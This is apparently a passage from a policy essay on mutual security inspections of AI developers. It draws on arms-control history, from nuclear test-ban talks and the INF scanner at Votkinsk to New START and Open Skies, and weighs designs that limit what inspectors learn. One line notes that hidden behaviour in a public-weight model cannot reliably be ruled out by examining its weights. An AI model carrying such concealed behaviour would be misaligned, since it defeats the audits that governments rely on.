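Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know all the numbers, including exactly how much a given level of access would help each side, though they can miss each other's cheating. In practice, W would have to guess S's exploitation rate. If the true rate were 3.5 and W put it at 4.5, W would reject a workable agreement. S could not easily correct the mistake, because proving the limits of its hackers' abilities would reveal the abilities themselves. S would also want to look harmless when asking for access and dangerous when negotiating its share, so W should give little weight to S's claims about its own abilities.

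The assumption that matters most for AI is that a state profits from what it has learned only through an open break, such as an attack or an arms build-up. Real intelligence services would much rather steal quietly and let the inspections go on. Suppose S did so, and the thefts reduced W's payoff by 0.5 over the life of the agreement. With equal rates, W would still be at least 0.7 better off than without a deal. With rates of 3.5 and 0.5, W gains at most 0.4 from the agreement, so the thefts would leave it worse off than if it had refused. Quiet theft, which the model leaves out, is the best argument for refusal, because the state with more to fear from it also gains less from the agreement.

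W could try to detect the thefts and threaten to leave the agreement. But even if it noticed a break-in, it would have trouble proving that inspectors' notes had helped.

The illustration also fixes the required access at 0.6 however the two sides divide the gains, whereas in the full model it varies with the division. A state that gains little from an agreement loses little if it is caught cheating. If S takes most of the benefit, W has less reason to keep its promises, and S may have to inspect more closely to be sure that W is complying.

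The model may make agreement look harder than it is, because Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections never help the inspected state. They reason that the state could have revealed any helpful information by itself. But repairs prompted by a security inspection would lower S's exploitation rate and improve W's position even without an agreement.

The condition determines only whether an acceptable agreement exists. Negotiators may still fail to reach one, particularly if each side expects the other to give in first. Governments that expect an agreement to last for decades have more reason to hold out for good terms.

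### Daley's feedback loop

In the model, the minimum and maximum levels of access stay fixed during negotiations. Daley argues that with AI they will move in directions that make agreement harder. His example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare any training run above a certain size, but the argument applies at least as well to security.

A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Politicians, generals and officials in the rival state, some of whom never wanted an agreement, point to the uncertainty and demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Daley thinks that AI speeds this up. Better analysis can find more violations in the same data but can also extract more secrets from them, so a technically better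 monitor may make agreement harder.

When there is little room for an agreement, a small change can rule it out. If the exploitation rates add up to 4, raising the required access from 0.6 to 0.65 would bring the illustration's sum to 10.1 and rule out a deal. Better tools that raised the combined rates to 4.2 would do the same, even if the required access stayed at 0.6.

Daley's historical example of a rising standard of proof comes from the debate over underground nuclear tests. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of a test ban argued from the assumptions that made this look easiest. The technique was real, but whether to accept the remaining risk was a political question. For a while, though, the loop ran in reverse between the Soviet Union and the United States. As seismologists got better at telling earthquakes from explosions, and found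 that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than they had thought, American negotiators asked for fewer inspections. The loop therefore describes a tendency, and Daley does not try to measure its strength.

He also points out that a state may refuse monitoring for a reason unrelated to spying. If it expects a short lead in AI to become permanent, it will not want to give its rival any warning, even through a system that leaks nothing.

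### Three inspections or seven

A ban on all nuclear tests failed in 1963 over inspections. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States argued that a few inspections each year were necessary because seismic signals alone could not always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. The Soviet Union replied that each side's own instruments were good enough.

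According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20, and withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev dropped his complete opposition to inspections in a letter of 19 December 1962, as the Arms Control Association recounts. By February 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections and Moscow would consider two or three. On 15 July Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that he would allow none, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor without entering each other's territory.

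This roughly fits the model. The two sides reached an agreement where each could watch the other from outside, but not where they needed inspectors. In the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reports assuring Khrushchev that the United States did not intend to use inspections for espionage. Khrushchev was not convinced, and told him that a mouse that finds cheese in a room will eat it. The American lead in long-range missiles gave Khrushchev reason to worry.

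The trade-off explains the final refusal better than it explains the argument over numbers. A country that could safely accept three inspections would not run a very different risk with seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements that did not come from seismologists, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* mentions disagreement even inside the Kennedy administration about how many inspections were necessary. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. Khrushchev believed that American officials had hinted that three would be enough, and when they then asked for more, he felt they had made a fool of him in front of his colleagues.

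He may also have wanted to keep testing. But according to a Hoover Institution history, Moscow had earlier resisted exempting underground tests from a ban, partly because it thought the Americans and British would be better at them. If it still thought so in 1963, it accepted a disadvantage to keep inspectors out, which suggests that its fear of spying was genuine.

### The laboratory exchanges

In the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began to exchange visits and ideas on how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for this in Beijing. Their purpose was very similar to what S and W's would be, since each country wanted the other to keep its most dangerous material away from thieves.

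In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing secrets about seven American nuclear warheads. It listed scientific exchanges with the weapons laboratories among China's ways of collecting information. The laboratories' cooperation with China ended in the uproar.

The Cox Report fits the minister's argument fairly well. American warheads were more advanced, so China had more to learn from contact between the laboratories, and many members of Congress judged the contact by that difference. They worried more about the value of American secrets than about any superiority in Chinese spying. It was the United States that became alarmed, despite its larger intelligence budget.

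The evidence against these particular exchanges was weak, though. The most notorious loss in the report, of information about the W-88 warhead, apparently happened before the exchanges began. In an April 1999 damage assessment, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had benefited from spying, but also from contacts with foreign scientists, published material and its own research, and that nobody could tell how much each had contributed.

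Another explanation is political. Republicans in Congress were already attacking President Clinton over his China policy and over Chinese money in the 1996 election campaign. China had its own reason to stop cooperating after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade on 7 May. Cooperation on guarding nuclear material later resumed through civilian agencies, and in 2016 a training centre that the United States had helped to equip opened in Beijing. American warheads were still more advanced than Chinese ones, so this inequality cannot have made cooperation impossible. Cooperation may have been able to resume simply because the weapons laboratories were no longer at its centre.

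### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators in Geneva drafted a protocol under which countries would have declared certain laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them. On 25 July 2001 the American representative, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would not catch countries that cheated and would put American security and commercial secrets at risk.

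Together, these two objections were that the visits would have shown too little to provide assurance and too much to be safe. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this means the trade-off was too severe for any level of access to be acceptable. The United States also had the world's largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme, so equal rules would have exposed it more than most other countries. The strongest state was again the one that refused, but it feared losing secrets to dozens of countries and companies rather than to one rival with better spies.

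Daley attributes the protocol's failure partly to ordinary political disputes over business confidentiality, biological defence and export controls. American officials worried that the protocol would give other countries grounds to challenge controls on the sale of equipment that could make weapons. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties, and announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects, including a copy of a Soviet-designed germ bomblet. Inspectors might have exposed the projects to enemies, or to lawyers who doubted that the Convention allowed such work.

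Other countries with similar secrets judged the risk differently. Britain had a large pharmaceutical industry and a military biodefence laboratory at Porton Down, but was willing to keep working from the same draft.

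## Inspections that reveal less

States that refuse inspections often object to what inspectors would see while answering their question, and engineers can sometimes design inspections that answer the same question but reveal less. If S has more capacity than W to exploit what it learns, W would want the design both to reduce what each side learns and to narrow the gap between them, but a design can do either without the other.

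In the earlier example of an open visit, S learned 20 facts it could use and W learned 9. The table adds three hypothetical designs.

| Inspection | S's usable facts | W's usable facts | Gap | S's gain ÷ W's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open visit | 20 | 9 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Both gains halved | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Removes mostly what S is better at using | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1.1 |
| One narrow answer, which S reads better | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 6.7 |

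Halving both gains halves the gap, but S still gains 2.2 times as much as W, so a minister who objected to the ratio could still object. W is safer, though, because S has 10 facts to use against it instead of 20. The narrow answer has by far the worst ratio but would be the safest for W, provided it still gave W enough information about S's developer. W should therefore consider how much S could do with its findings before it considers the ratio. In the trade-off model, too, an agreement depends on the sum of the two exploitation rates, so halving both can make one possible.

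### Anytime, anywhere

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but these missiles were small and rode on launchers that could move at night, so each side wanted inspectors on the other's territory.

Coe and Vaynman report that in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", which meant almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it expected the inspectors to study what its weapons could and could not do.

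The demand was formally reciprocal, and as a treaty came closer American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories. They worried about exposing stealth technology, advanced radar and manufacturing processes. Critics nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal plant. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether. In 1988 William Burns, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that inspections of this kind would have put American security at unnecessary risk.

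The United States could propose narrower inspections because it had funded the research early. In late 1983, after the first round of talks broke off, the Pentagon asked Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, for ways to monitor the gates of a missile factory. Sandia's engineers began specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site. The United States then proposed close monitoring of one production site on each side. Toivanen (2017), in *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, concludes that this preparation mattered. The tools existed before negotiators raised the subject, but they became useful only after the politics had shifted.

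Most of that shift happened in Moscow. Several Soviet agencies studied the question between 1985 and 1987 and decided that their earlier fears had been exaggerated. In late summer 1986 Shevardnadze began telling military leaders that the American demands were "harmless enough". Oleg Grinevsky, a security adviser to Gorbachev, argued in the Politburo that inspections of conventional forces would also give the Soviet Union useful information about American ones.

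By 1987 the Soviets were sometimes asking for more inspection than the Americans would accept. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the factory gates, while the Soviets were offering to let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs. But in November 1987, less than a month before the INF Treaty was signed, the remaining disputes were mostly about verification, and the Americans were trying to exempt some of their sites from inspection.

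Coe and Vaynman credit both the narrower design and the Soviet change of mind, and the historical record is not enough to separate their effects. Gorbachev's government wanted agreements in general, and its leaders had come to see inspections as more embarrassing for the generals than dangerous for the country. An earlier Soviet leadership might have rejected inspections even with a better scanner.

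### The scanner at Votkinsk

American inspectors went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, where a factory had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked alike from outside and their first stages were identical, so the factory could have shipped an SS-20 in a closed canister and declared it an SS-25. Inspectors could have ruled this out by opening every canister, but they would also have learned a good deal about the SS-25.

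The Americans built CargoScan, a very large X-ray machine for railway wagons. According to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, it measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage, which differed between the SS-20 and SS-25. Inspectors used it only on missiles above an agreed length.

Soviet inspectors had the matching right to watch a factory in Magna, Utah. They had closed-circuit television, gate switches and their own measurements, but no X-ray machine, presumably because the plant was not making a permitted missile that looked like a banned one.

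The hosts also limited what inspectors could learn off duty. An American nurse at Votkinsk wrote that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask a day ahead to leave, and went out only under escort. These restrictions reduced the collateral information that the CIA had expected to benefit from in 1951.

According to FAS, Soviet officials had to approve the machine's technical documents, then the equipment and operating procedures, before the Americans could scan anything. The Americans declared the machine ready in February 1990, but the Soviets disagreed, raising questions about X-ray safety, joint procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. Lifflander (2015), who was one of the American inspectors, adds in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets were also uneasy about the effect of X-rays on the missile's solid fuel and about what design details the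 images might show.

On 1 March the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan a missile that had come out of the gate on a wagon. The two sides moved it into a nearby building and watched it together for over a week, until the Soviets announced on 9 March that it was leaving. The American commander asked them to open the canister, which the treaty allowed, and the inspectors shone torches along the missile and confirmed that it looked like an SS-25. Two more missiles left unscanned the same day. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the site and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could do under the treaty (FAS). Scanning began by the end of the month.

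By delaying the scanner, the Soviets ended up showing the Americans more of one missile than the scanner would have. The dispute was still reasonable, because inspectors can send images on tape to analysts in Washington. The inspected side therefore needs to control what inspectors keep as well as what they see. Soviet officials later accused the Americans of collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. The extra area could have shown a part of the missile that the Americans had no right to examine. The Soviets could make this complaint only because they could check the machine's output.

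Nobody has published an estimate of what either side's intelligence services gained from the two factories. The scanner showed the Americans less than open canisters would have, and limiting each side to one factory reduced what both could learn. There is no evidence on whether this narrowed the gap between the two sides' gains.

### Hiding the measurement

CargoScan still showed inspectors a picture, whereas an *information barrier* measures something secret and displays only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail.

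Engineers developed this kind of inspection for nuclear warheads. American and Russian treaties have mostly limited missiles and bombers, partly because anyone who measures a warhead closely enough to prove it is real also learns about its design. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need a way to check them without revealing their design, or a state could hand over fakes.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) describe building and testing such a barrier.

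1. The two sides agree on a genuine warhead part to serve as a template, for example by taking one from a deployed weapon chosen at random. They also agree on short time windows in which to count neutrons.
2. Inspectors check the counting circuit. It has about 500 ordinary parts, each around a centimetre across, which they can X-ray or take apart. Technicians set the time windows and then disconnect every digital instrument.
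3. The host places a foil of enriched uranium in the beam, in front of the template. Only the host knows how thick it is.
4. A generator fires pulses of neutrons through the foil and the template. Faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. The number arriving in a given window therefore depends on the material in the way.
5. The circuit throws away every signal outside the windows before anything can record it. A row of lights shows the count.
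6. The host replaces the template with the part under inspection and leaves the same foil in place. If the counts match, the inspectors accept the part as genuine.

The inspectors cannot infer the design from the count, because they do not know how much of the absorption the foil causes. The raw signal, which might reveal more, passes through only 15 of the 500 parts.

The test used plates of highly enriched uranium as the template and plates of depleted uranium as a fake. The counts matched for genuine material and differed for the fake. Nobody has tried this circuit on a warhead.

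The circuit is deliberately old-fashioned. A modern chip has millions of transistors too small for X-ray imaging to show, so neither side could prove to the other that the chip had no hidden functions. Other researchers have suggested using 1980s computers for the same reason. Kowitt and colleagues admit that somebody could still tamper with a part in the factory or during shipping. They also don't settle how to authenticate the rest of the equipment, including the detector, the power supply and the cables.

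### What a pass could mean

Daley turns the principle behind such devices into a requirement for monitoring AI, which he calls *filterability*. The answer about compliance must be separable from all other information, and the inspected side must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He wants a technical body to test in advance how much each mechanism leaks, including when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other data. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but does not think it shows that a whole inspection system could withstand a state's intelligence service. He writes that it is still conjecture whether monitoring of large AI data centres can be filterable against such an opponent.

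Security inspections are harder to filter than missile inspections, because even a "fail" with no details is useful to a thief. There is also no template, because no AI developer would be accepted by both governments as a model of good security. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI in general has no equivalent of the neutron detector that INF inspectors used to tell missile types apart. Trained experts could validate such a measurement against an objective standard, but nothing comparable exists for catching harmful AI behaviour in advance.

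Some security questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a server runs the updated software. So a pass would have to mean something like "on this date, the developer met all the controls on this list", with the list written to match one of RAND's security levels.

Better engineering can remove everything an inspection reveals except its answer, but a reliable answer always reveals something. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit of information to someone who thought both replies equally likely. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), a paper on proving that a person wrote a text, includes a theorem on how little a reliable check can reveal. If genuine and fake candidates are equally common, a check that always accepts the genuine ones and wrongly accepts 5.8% of the fakes must reveal at least 0.81 bits each time. A simple accept-or-reject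 answer reveals one bit, which is close to that minimum.

The number of bits in an inspection result measures how surprising the result is, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Suppose S is already 95% sure that W's developer would pass. S learns almost nothing from a pass (0.07 bits). A fail gives S 4.3 bits, and might also lead it to move its best hackers to this target.

Inspectors can make a failed result harder to exploit by combining questions. If they check 40 controls and report 40 answers, S gets a list of W's weak points. A single combined answer hides which control failed. W also learns less, because it cannot tell from a fail whether S's developer was late with one software update or has no staff vetting at all.

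A better approach is to give the developer the same checking equipment in advance. The developer can then test itself in private, fix what fails, and invite the inspectors when it is ready, so that others see only a pass. If it misses the agreed deadline, its rival will suspect a problem but won't know what it is. The drawback is that developers would prepare for the items on the list and might neglect everything else.

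### Sealed hardware and signed logs

For AI developers, the nearest thing to an information barrier is a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also issue a signed statement of which program it ran. Inside such an environment, a developer could feed its access records into a program that both governments had approved. The inspectors would receive only the signed answer.

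Signed logs could supply the records without naming staff. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so inspectors can detect later changes to an entry. A log could show that two different people approved every transfer of a model's weights while identifying them only by code numbers. Leaving out names would reduce what both the United States and China learn. It would also help narrow the gap in how well they can exploit inspections, because China is probably better placed to recruit the people an inspection report names.

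The seal and the signature prove only that the agreed program processed the records it was given, and that nobody has changed those records since. If the developer keeps a second copy of the weights on a machine that writes no log, the answer will be wrong about the company even though it matches the log.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) extends the idea to questions that no simple program could settle. An AI auditor reads a private collection of code inside sealed hardware and returns signed answers without releasing the code. The strongest models do not yet run inside such hardware, though according to the paper, newer AI chips should make this possible. The system limits the questions to stop a malicious questioner from reconstructing the code one question at a time, and the paper proves that no session can leak more than about 80 bits.

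An 80-bit limit protects a model's weights well, since a terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits, but it protects a company's defences much less well. If S has a list of a developer's 4,000 employees, it needs only about 43 bits to identify the four who approve transfers. A single session could in principle reveal all four names, so a security inspection would also need restrictions on what inspectors may ask about.

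An AI auditor raises a further problem because it has to verify that the hardware around it is sealed. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how various models judge this from the evidence they receive. The models reacted when a proof of security failed but did not reliably recognise valid proofs, so people or ordinary software would have to check the seal.

It is also unclear whose model would do the auditing. Chinese officials are unlikely to let a closed American model read their leading developer's security records, and American officials are just as unlikely to accept a closed Chinese model. The two governments could agree on a model with public weights, which both could examine beforehand, but researchers cannot reliably rule out hidden behaviour by examining weights.

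Most proposals for sealed hardware concern rules on training and deploying AI, but security inspections could reuse parts of them. Drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues suggest devices that would intercept the data passing between AI chips, and small computing clusters that both sides could physically secure and use to analyse sensitive records. They expect determined states to be able to get round the technical approaches until engineers make substantial progress. They define confidentiality mainly as protecting models, data and code from theft, which covers how much an inspector learns but not whether one state's inspectors could do more with it than the other's.

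Scher and Thiergart think sealed hardware could let countries test each other's models without seeing them, but they warn that current AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. This problem is worse in a security inspection, which tests whether the developer can keep such states out. Trusting a result from sealed chips in the developer's own data centre would partly assume the security being tested, so the check would have to run on separate equipment that both sides guard.

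Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 published hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The mechanisms that treaties need most were the least mature. For meters built into chips, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips had them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 mechanisms and treats loss of privacy as a drawback, but the ranking is informal, so it cannot be used to tell how much a rival would learn from any of them.

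### Tests the host runs

Inspectors can watch the developer's own team attack a defence, and so learn whether it works without learning how to beat it. INF inspectors similarly watched the other side destroy its own missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a host cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors see, under a procedure called managed access.

The inspectors would choose the targets at random from an agreed list on the day of the test, so the developer could not prepare only the parts it expected to show. They would see where the attack stopped, but not the tools or screens.

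A developer might send a weak team. To guard against this, the two sides could hide dummy flaws in a purpose-built copy of the system and see whether the team finds them. If they hid five, a team that misses half of all flaws would find all five only about 3% of the time. The inspectors would learn how good the team is without learning anything about the real defences.

Witnessed tests reduce S's main advantage, which is that its skilled inspectors would notice more on an open visit. But W's inspectors are less likely than S's to spot a rigged test. Witnessed tests would therefore expose W to less harm than open visits, but they might also give it less assurance. W could need to borrow experts from an ally to help spot rigged tests.

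*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes restricted access, for independent audits of AI companies' safety and security. Companies would show some material only on site, to a few members of the audit team, and AI models would summarise whatever was too sensitive for any person to see. The proposal sets four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. A rival government would want level 4, because it would suspect the developer and its state of working together.

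### Repair before departure

States could also require inspectors to leave their findings on site until the developer has dealt with them. The inspectors would write their notes on the host's machines, the developer would repair what it could, and the inspectors would test again. They would then report home which standard the developer had met and describe any unsolved problems in general terms.

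Suppose that 12 of S's 20 usable facts in the opening table are flaws the developer can fix quickly, and 8 are lasting facts such as layout and staff roles. Suppose also that W has 2 fixable flaws and 7 lasting facts. Repair then leaves S with 8 usable facts and W with 7, which nearly closes the gap. This result depends on S's advantage being in hacking, where findings expire. If S's advantage were in recruiting people, 12 of its facts might be lasting and 8 fixable, and repair would leave S with 12 against W's 7. Repair also removes the benefit of speed, since a service that needs two days to exploit a flaw and one that needs two months would both be too late.

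Some repairs take longer than any visit. The PHP fix, for example, took 71 days. In the meantime, the developer could take the affected machine offline or switch off the faulty feature. If it can do neither, the inspectors will go home knowing about a flaw that can still be exploited.

S's inspectors might also find ten flaws and report only nine. W could not prove that they had kept one back, and the withheld flaw would probably be the most useful to S. This is a good reason to combine repair with witnessed tests, because when the host's team does the searching, the inspectors rarely know of a flaw that the host does not.

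Developers might, however, let their security slip between visits, knowing that they can fix any flaws before anyone reports them. Inspectors could report how many serious flaws they found, without details, so that a company that starts every inspection with many flaws gets a reputation for it. This would help W judge S's developer, but S's services would also learn how often W's developer makes mistakes.

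### Tampering, repetition and better analysts

The inspecting state fears that the host will feed false data to the inspection equipment, and the host fears that the equipment contains something the inspectors did not declare. The host's fear is worse at an AI developer than at a missile factory, because a device that reads the traffic between AI chips would sit close to the model's weights. A hidden function in it could be more useful to a thief than anything an inspector might notice on a tour.

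The two governments could build several copies of a device and let each side pick some at random to take apart, then use one of the rest. They could keep it off every network and destroy it after the visit. Ansari argues that equipment should show when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because nobody can make equipment that resists all tampering. Such seals protect a device after both sides have checked it, but not against a function that its maker hid in it at the start. Kowitt and colleagues' use of 500 large parts is the best answer so far to that problem, but nobody knows how to analyse an AI developer's logs with so few parts.

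Inspectors can learn more from a series of yes-or-no answers than from any one of them. If they may ask whether more than a given number of people can read the weights, and may choose the number each time, twelve answers are enough to find the exact figure for a company of 4,000. Fixed questions reveal information more slowly, because this month's answer is usually the same as last month's, but a changed answer still shows that something has happened at the company. The treaty could fix the questions in advance and rule out follow-ups, but that would also stop inspectors from pursuing a suspicious answer, which is often how they catch cheating.

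Finally, a stronger analyst can infer more from the same narrow answer. Suppose W's developer misses its deadline in March and passes in June. S's services may notice that W's developer advertised in April for specialists in controlling staff access, and guess what the problem was. W's services, seeing a similar delay at S's developer, might learn only that there had been a problem. Fixed dates for every result would hide some of this, but as Daley points out, no agreement can control what a state infers from other sources.

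W can try to measure the danger before it signs by giving its analysts everything S probably knows, along with a sample of the answers S would receive, and seeing what they work out. Because W's analysts are weaker than S's, the exercise will underestimate what S could learn. W could ask an ally with better analysts to run it, but would then have to show the ally the same material about W's developer.

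## Unequal terms, compensation and promises not to use findings

If narrower inspections still leave W too exposed, S and W can change the terms instead. They could give S less access than W, compensate the side that does worse, open their developers to inspection gradually, or promise not to exploit what they learn.

### Unequal access

Any proposal for unequal access would come from W. S might get two visits a year while W gets four, or S's inspectors might be limited to documents and interviews while W's watch live tests. Both sides could check compliance by counting visits. S's politicians would object because they would have to defend giving W's inspectors more access than S's get, and the only honest explanation is that S's hackers are dangerous.

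W has a good argument for giving S less access. S's spies already know more about W's developer, and S's inspectors notice more on each visit, so S may need less access to be equally sure. In the earlier illustration, two states with exploitation rates of 4.5 and 0.5 could not reach an agreement if each needed an access level of 0.6. If S could manage with 0.4, it could secure 4 + 4.5 × 0.4 = 5.8 by breaking the agreement, and W could still secure 3.8. These sum to 9.6, below the total of 10, so an agreement becomes possible.

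However, governments argue over inequality even when the rules are identical. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each make 18 inspections a year. They suspended inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 the United States gave notice that it intended to inspect again, and within a day Russia exempted all its sites from inspection under a clause meant for exceptional cases.

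The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) that American terms were "creating unilateral advantages for the United States". It said that American allies had closed their airspace to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors and that countries on the route had tightened their visa rules, while American inspectors faced neither problem. It also cited the pandemic.

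Washington denied all this. A State Department spokesman said that sanctions "don't prevent Russian inspectors" from working in the United States (Bugos, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, 2022). The department later said that the clause covered difficulties at particular sites and that Russia had named none (*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, 2023).

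Russia complained that it could not use its equal rights, a problem that a few flight permits might have settled. The complaint was probably at least partly a pretext. Russia kept exchanging data and notifications about its nuclear forces that summer (Bugos (2022), in *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections*), so it stopped only the part of the treaty that put Americans on its bases. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation altogether in February 2023, he gave a reason unrelated to visas. He accused NATO of helping Ukraine to strike Russian air bases and asked, "And now they want to come and inspect our bases?" (CNN (2023)). The treaty expired three years later without another inspection.

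Putin objected to what an enemy might do with the findings, and that objection would have applied however many visits each side had. But Moscow had first complained about parity, presumably because other governments would find that easier to accept. If a government can cite closed airspace to halt inspections under equal rules, one that wanted to leave an openly unequal agreement could justify it much more easily.

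### Who gained from Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which members flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another, shows that states will sometimes accept unequal quotas. The number of flights a country had to admit depended roughly on its size, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993). The United States had to admit 42 a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. Small countries could accept lower numbers without embarrassment because one formula covered everybody, and any two members had equal rights over each other.

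S and W could look for a neutral-sounding formula that gives S fewer visits, such as a fixed number per data centre if W has fewer of them. But a neutral-sounding formula might just as easily favour S. For example, allocating visits in proportion to unreleased models would probably give Chinese inspectors more access than American ones.

S could also leave some of its rights unused. According to an earlier paper by the Congressional Research Service, the United States planned only nine Open Skies flights in the treaty's first year. S could privately agree to make half the visits it was entitled to. W could easily check whether S did this, and S's politicians could still point to an equal treaty. But S could return to its full quota at any time without breaking a rule.

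Equal quotas did not stop an argument over who gained more from the Open Skies Treaty. Cecil Haney, who commanded US nuclear forces, told Congress in 2016 that the treaty was a "critical component" of Russian intelligence collection against the United States, as the Stimson Center reports. Vincent Stewart, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress the same year that digital cameras gave Russia "a significant advantage" (Brookings' *The case for Open Skies*). In May 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, announced that the United States would leave, partly because Russia appeared to be using the flights to choose targets for precision weapons.

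Other American officials disagreed. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who oversaw the navy's nuclear missiles, said the images were about as sharp as those sold by commercial satellite companies and added only "incremental value" to what Russia learned by other means (Federation of American Scientists, *Two Views of the Open Skies Treaty*). Critics of the withdrawal pointed out that the administration was also calling the treaty obsolete because anyone could buy better pictures. If so, Russia could hardly be getting irreplaceable images from its flights (Reif and Bugos 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*).

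Russia argued that the treaty put it at a disadvantage. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) reported more than 500 flights over Russia and estimated that Americans flew over Russia about twice as often as Russians flew over the United States. The State Department put the ratio at nearly three to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The ministry also pointed out that NATO members shared their images of Russia and did not fly over one another, while Russia had no comparable partners to share with. A former American official told Reif and Bugos that the flights had helped the United States track Russian railways that might carry nuclear warheads.

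Critics of the treaty argued that Russia gained more because America already had better satellites. Brookings replied that Russia had less to learn because American society was so open. These claims are hard to reconcile because the critics considered what America already knew about Russia, while Brookings considered what Russia already knew about America.

Whether access was measured by share of territory or by area could also produce a grievance. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its Baltic enclave, to 500 kilometres, and the United States retaliated with limits around Hawaii. The Russian ministry complained that one flight could photograph at least 77% of Kaliningrad but only 2.7% of Alaska, where similar distance rules applied. However, 2.7% of Alaska is roughly three times the area of the whole Kaliningrad region.

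S and W would have similar arguments every year over whether to count visits, sites, hours or staff interviewed, and each would pick the unit that made it appear worse off.

### Paying for the difference

If S and W prefer equal visits, the side that gains more could make a concession on something else. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) encourages American negotiators to consider such asymmetric bargains. It cites the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Similarly, S could offer W advanced chips, access to its market or a limit on its own AI development.

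S would offer compensation if it wanted inspections more than W did. Companies that stood to lose from the concession would object, as would officials who thought W ought to want secure models anyway. W could count chips on delivery, and a tariff cut is public, but a limit on S's AI development would be much harder to check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs or data centres, but the more reliable ones need inspectors on site or special features in the chips. If S promised to limit its development in return for inspections, W would need further inspections to verify that promise.

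Timing is also a problem, because a government can withdraw a concession but cannot recover a secret once inspectors have learned it. Perkovich's *No Losers* notes that the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 although Iran was complying with it. Iran lost its relief from American sanctions and could not undo what inspectors had learned. W should therefore want payment before each visit. S will prefer to pay afterwards, since W could otherwise take the money and refuse the inspection.

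In the earlier numerical example, S had to receive most of the benefit, so any compensation might have to go from W, the weaker exploiter, to S, the stronger. W's government would find such a payment very hard to defend in public because it would look like protection money.

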